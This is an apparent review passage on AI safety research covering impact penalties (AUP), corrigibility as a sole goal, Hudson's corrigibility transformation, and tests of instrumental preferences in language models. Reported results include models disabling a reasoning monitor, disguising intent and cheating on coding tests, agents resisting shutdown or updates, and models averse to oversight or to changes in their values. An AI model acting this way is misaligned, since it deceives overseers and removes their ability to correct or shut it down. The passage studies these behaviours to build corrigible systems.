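$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,a_0)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,a_0)}$$

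where a larger $\lambda$ makes the agent more cautious.

Suppose a robot cook has three auxiliary tasks (making an omelette, soup and bread) and $\lambda$ is 20. If the robot does nothing, it could earn 10 from each task, or 30 in total.

| What the robot does | Reward for the dish | Attainable from omelette, soup, bread | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rushes and breaks the spare eggs | 8 | 4, 10, 10 | 4 | 4 |
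| Cooks carefully | 6 | 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Cooks carefully and clears the counters | 6 | 12, 12, 12 | 4 | 2 |

The penalty stops the robot from rushing but also discourages it from clearing the counters, because AUP counts increases as well as decreases. Counting both helps avoid giving the agent a reason to manipulate or protect particular abilities. By contrast, Wentworth and Lorell's chef would clear the counters for the others.

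AUP also protects the agent's own abilities rather than other people's. If a robot locked the kitchen and kept the key, nobody else could cook, but the penalty would be zero because the robot could still make everything it could before. The formula doesn't reward the robot for telling the chefs where it put the eggs, either.

AUP's advantage is that researchers have tested it. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that it produced conservative but effective behaviour in a range of small grid worlds, even when the auxiliary rewards were random. AUP also compared favourably with a method that preserves the agent's ability to reach different states. The result with random rewards is encouraging for Wentworth and Lorell because it suggests that an agent can avoid much damage without knowing what people ultimately want. But these tests are small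 and several years old.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces the $Q_i$ with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts $\lambda$ during use. The adjustment gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, so developers wouldn't have to guess the right level of caution in advance.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, take almost the opposite approach to Wentworth and Lorell. Their proposal, CAST, gives an AI one terminal goal, to empower its principal to understand, guide, correct and shut it down. Everything else is instrumental to that goal. The AI preserves itself only because the principal may need it, and this reason disappears when the principal tells it to shut down. If it learns English, it does so to let the principal correct it in words. This AI always has somebody to ask, so it doesn't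 have the problem of the missing principal.

In one of the short stories Potham and Harms offer for training, an AI notices an open refrigerator door. It shuts the door and tells the principal, who can reopen it if they wanted the food to get warm. Leaving the door open by mistake could let the food spoil, which nobody can undo. In another story, the principal orders the AI to throw away all the food in the pantry, and it gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. Potham and Harms count this as a failure because the AI is pursuing something other than the principal's power to correct it.

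They also count it as a failure if the AI refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. Other people's safety therefore depends heavily on who the principal is. Potham and Harms recommend certification for principals, audits, and technical limits that block some harmful actions whatever the principal says. Wentworth and Lorell's version is attractive, if anyone could make it work, because an AI that respected everyone's subgoals would make safety depend less on one person's character.

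One hope for this approach is that corrigibility will reinforce itself, because an AI that wants its principal to be able to correct it also wants to get better at helping the principal do so. Christiano made a similar argument about errors that correct themselves, and both arguments are weak when the error concerns control itself.

Their paper contains a research plan but no experiments. They propose training models of 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters with several methods, including comparisons that reward deference. They would then test whether a model that has learned only corrigibility can follow an instruction such as being helpful and honest towards customers, and whether it drops that instruction when the principal gives a conflicting one. Essentially no empirical work had followed by October 2025, according to the summary of an interview with Harms recorded that month.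 In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Jeremy Gillen doubts that an early attempt at CAST would make a superintelligent AI behave any better.

### Making an existing goal corrigible

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* leaves the original goal in place and changes how the agent scores its actions. The method has three parts:

1. The agent gets the option of refusing any update or shutdown request at no cost. It then has no reason to pay for other ways of avoiding requests.
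2. Each action earns the total reward that the agent would expect under the original goal if it refused, whether or not it actually refuses.
3. Accepting earns a small bonus $\delta$.

For a base action $a$, with $a_0$ for taking it while refusing and $a_1$ for taking it while accepting, the scores are

$$R_C(s,a_0) = Q(s,a_0), \qquad R_C(s,a_1) = Q(s,a_0) + \delta$$

The agent picks the highest-scoring action at each step and doesn't add up future scores. Like an act-based agent, it treats each score as the action's total worth, but it predicts the score itself instead of using a person's judgement.

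In one of Hudson's tests, an agent must cross a tile that requests shutdown 90% of the time, unless it has first pressed a button that disables the tile. Reaching the goal earns 32, the discount factor is 0.95 and the bonus is 8. Suppose the direct route takes five moves and the detour to the button takes seven. (These lengths are invented.) If we treat each route as a single choice, the scores are:

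| Route and response | Expected reward under the original goal | Transformed score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, refuse shutdown | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Direct, accept shutdown | 2.6 | 34.1 |
| Button first, refuse shutdown | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| Button first, accept shutdown | 23.5 | 31.5 |

Under the original goal, the agent takes the direct route and refuses. If developers simply remove the option to refuse, pressing the button becomes the best plan, at 23.5 against 2.6. The transformed agent takes the direct route and accepts.

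The trained agents' behavior mostly matched these figures. Hudson trained each design 64 times. In the two environments where shutdown requests could arrive through the approved channel, the transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of runs, about as often as a request came from the tile. No other design accepted shutdown in more than 10% of runs. Agents that couldn't refuse pressed the button in 63% and 80% of runs.

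A second test used updates instead of shutdown. Agents collected fruit, and picking certain unripe fruit could trigger an update that would make them stop picking unripe fruit. In one version, transformed agents accepted 98% of these updates, compared with 5% for standard agents. Agents given a large reward for being updated accepted 96%, but they often ignored ripe fruit to look for updates.

Hudson also tried the idea on three language models (Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo) by describing the goal in the prompt. The models had to write code that passed tests, and they could pass only by cheating. A second model read their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. Models that knew they could disable this monitor did so 73% of the time when their goal was simply to pass. When the prompt gave them the transformed version of that goal, they disabled it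 1% of the time. Attempts to disguise their reasoning also fell, from 17% to almost zero, but the models still cheated in 92% of cases.

That last figure is consistent with the theory, under which a system will accept correction but may still have a bad goal. A transformed agent trained on a reward that confuses means with ends might still sit at the top of the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge, but it would have no incentive to stop people from retraining it. The language-model test shows that these models can follow a description of the goal, but not that training would make them adopt it reliably.

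The theory also assumes that blocking an update always leaves the agent at least slightly worse off, and that the original goal doesn't include self-preservation as an end in itself. An agent could still do a lot of damage before anyone asks it to stop, or block a request as an unintended side effect. Hudson suggests combining the method with research on cautious behaviour, such as attainable utility preservation (AUP).

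### What a reward model would have to learn

Training Wentworth and Lorell's agent on human comparisons would require a reward model that captures the constraints. A single value function fitted alongside the reward has several gaps as a source of those constraints, although it seems like a natural one because it records how much people want each state.

A value function fitted to human preferences adds everyone's interests together. Suppose a robot can finish the same dish in two ways. The first leaves the pastry chef and the grill chef each able to do work worth 10. The second gives the grill chef's counter to the pastry chef, who can then do work worth 18, while the grill chef can do work worth only 4. If raters care about the restaurant's total, they prefer the second way 88% of the time, because it totals 22 rather than 20. A value function fitted to these answers would score the second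 way higher, but a constraint against making anyone's work much harder would forbid it.

One commenter on the proposal suggested maximising the product of several utilities instead of their sum. The first way then scores 100 and the second 72, and any plan that left one chef with nothing would score zero. But the system needs a separate value for each chef to calculate a product.

It would therefore have to learn many value functions. Developers could show people two kitchens and ask which they would rather have if they were about to make an omelette, then ask the same about soup and bread. Under the logistic formula, the answers would give the difference in value between the two kitchens for each task. These learned functions could replace the auxiliary rewards in AUP. If developers want the robot to help, they could penalize only decreases in value.

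Putting different people's values on one scale is harder, because the same loss would look smaller when it happened to a careless rater than to a careful one.

The description of each state would also have to include what people know. If it includes where the eggs are but not whether the other chefs know this, telling them doesn't change the state, so no value function can reward it. Raters would need to see that the chefs lose time looking for eggs when nobody tells them.

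Developers would have to reward changes in these values rather than the values themselves, or the robot might clear the counters and then stay in the clean kitchen to keep collecting reward. They would also have to decide whose values to learn, since animals such as squirrels don't compare clips, and relearn those values when the uses of things change.

Nobody seems to have trained the agent that Wentworth and Lorell propose. They suggest training a system to work with many copies of itself, or with other systems, on shared goals in a fairly general environment. This would test whether working together on a shared goal, as the chefs do, produces the constraints. Testing whether those constraints extend to everyone's goals would require a further stage, in which the trained system works near agents whose goals it has no reason to share and whose resources it could gain by taking.

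### Whether trained models value things as means

A few studies have tested whether existing language models treat anything as a means to an end. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had models choose between two written outcomes at a time and fitted a utility to each outcome. They then wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two final states. For example, one starting state might lead to the good final state 70% of the time, and the other 20%.

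Suppose one starting state has a 70% chance of leading to a good ending, another has a 20% chance, and both otherwise lead to a bad ending. If a model gives the good ending a utility of 10 and the bad one 0, and values the starting states only as means to those endings, their utilities should be 7 and 2. Mazeika and colleagues chose the rewards for the two endings that best reproduced all four utilities, and measured how close the fit was. The fit was better for larger models. It stayed poor when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, so the method doesn't find instrumental structure in everything.

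This suggests that larger models' stated preferences reflect which states lead to which outcomes. But a model could also give a useful starting state a high utility because its training text praises both that state and its outcome. A stricter test would be to tell the model that the state no longer leads to the outcome and see whether the model stops preferring that state, as with Alice and the vegetables that do nothing for her health.

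*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) comes closer to this. It gave models trade-offs in a game and tested whether they still avoided things like oversight or losing computing hardware when no future rounds remained. If they disliked these only as threats to their later score, the dislike should have faded. GPT-4o became less averse to losing hardware but much more sensitive to oversight. Gemini 2.5 Pro's aversions persisted, and those of the Claude models grew stronger. These aversions therefore don't look purely instrumental, although they may be habits from training rather than terminal preferences.

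Mazeika and colleagues also described futures in which a model's preferences had reversed. Larger models disliked these futures more when the reversed preference was stronger. The researchers say this doesn't show that current models resist changes to their values. It also doesn't show why the models dislike such changes. A model could object because the new preferences would interfere with what it wants now, or because it wants to keep its preferences for their own sake. Removing terminal goals would be relevant to both reasons, but Hudson's method covers only the first.

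Stated preferences may also have little influence on what models do. In Mazeika and colleagues' tests, the largest models gave their highest-utility option in more than 60% of open-ended questions, but a model gives up nothing by naming a favourite painting. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between preferences and behaviour across a range of recent models, though its tests excluded the latest frontier models because of cost. If a model doesn't act to get what it says it prefers, knowing that a preference has an instrumental form does little to help us predict whether the model will leave resources for others to use.
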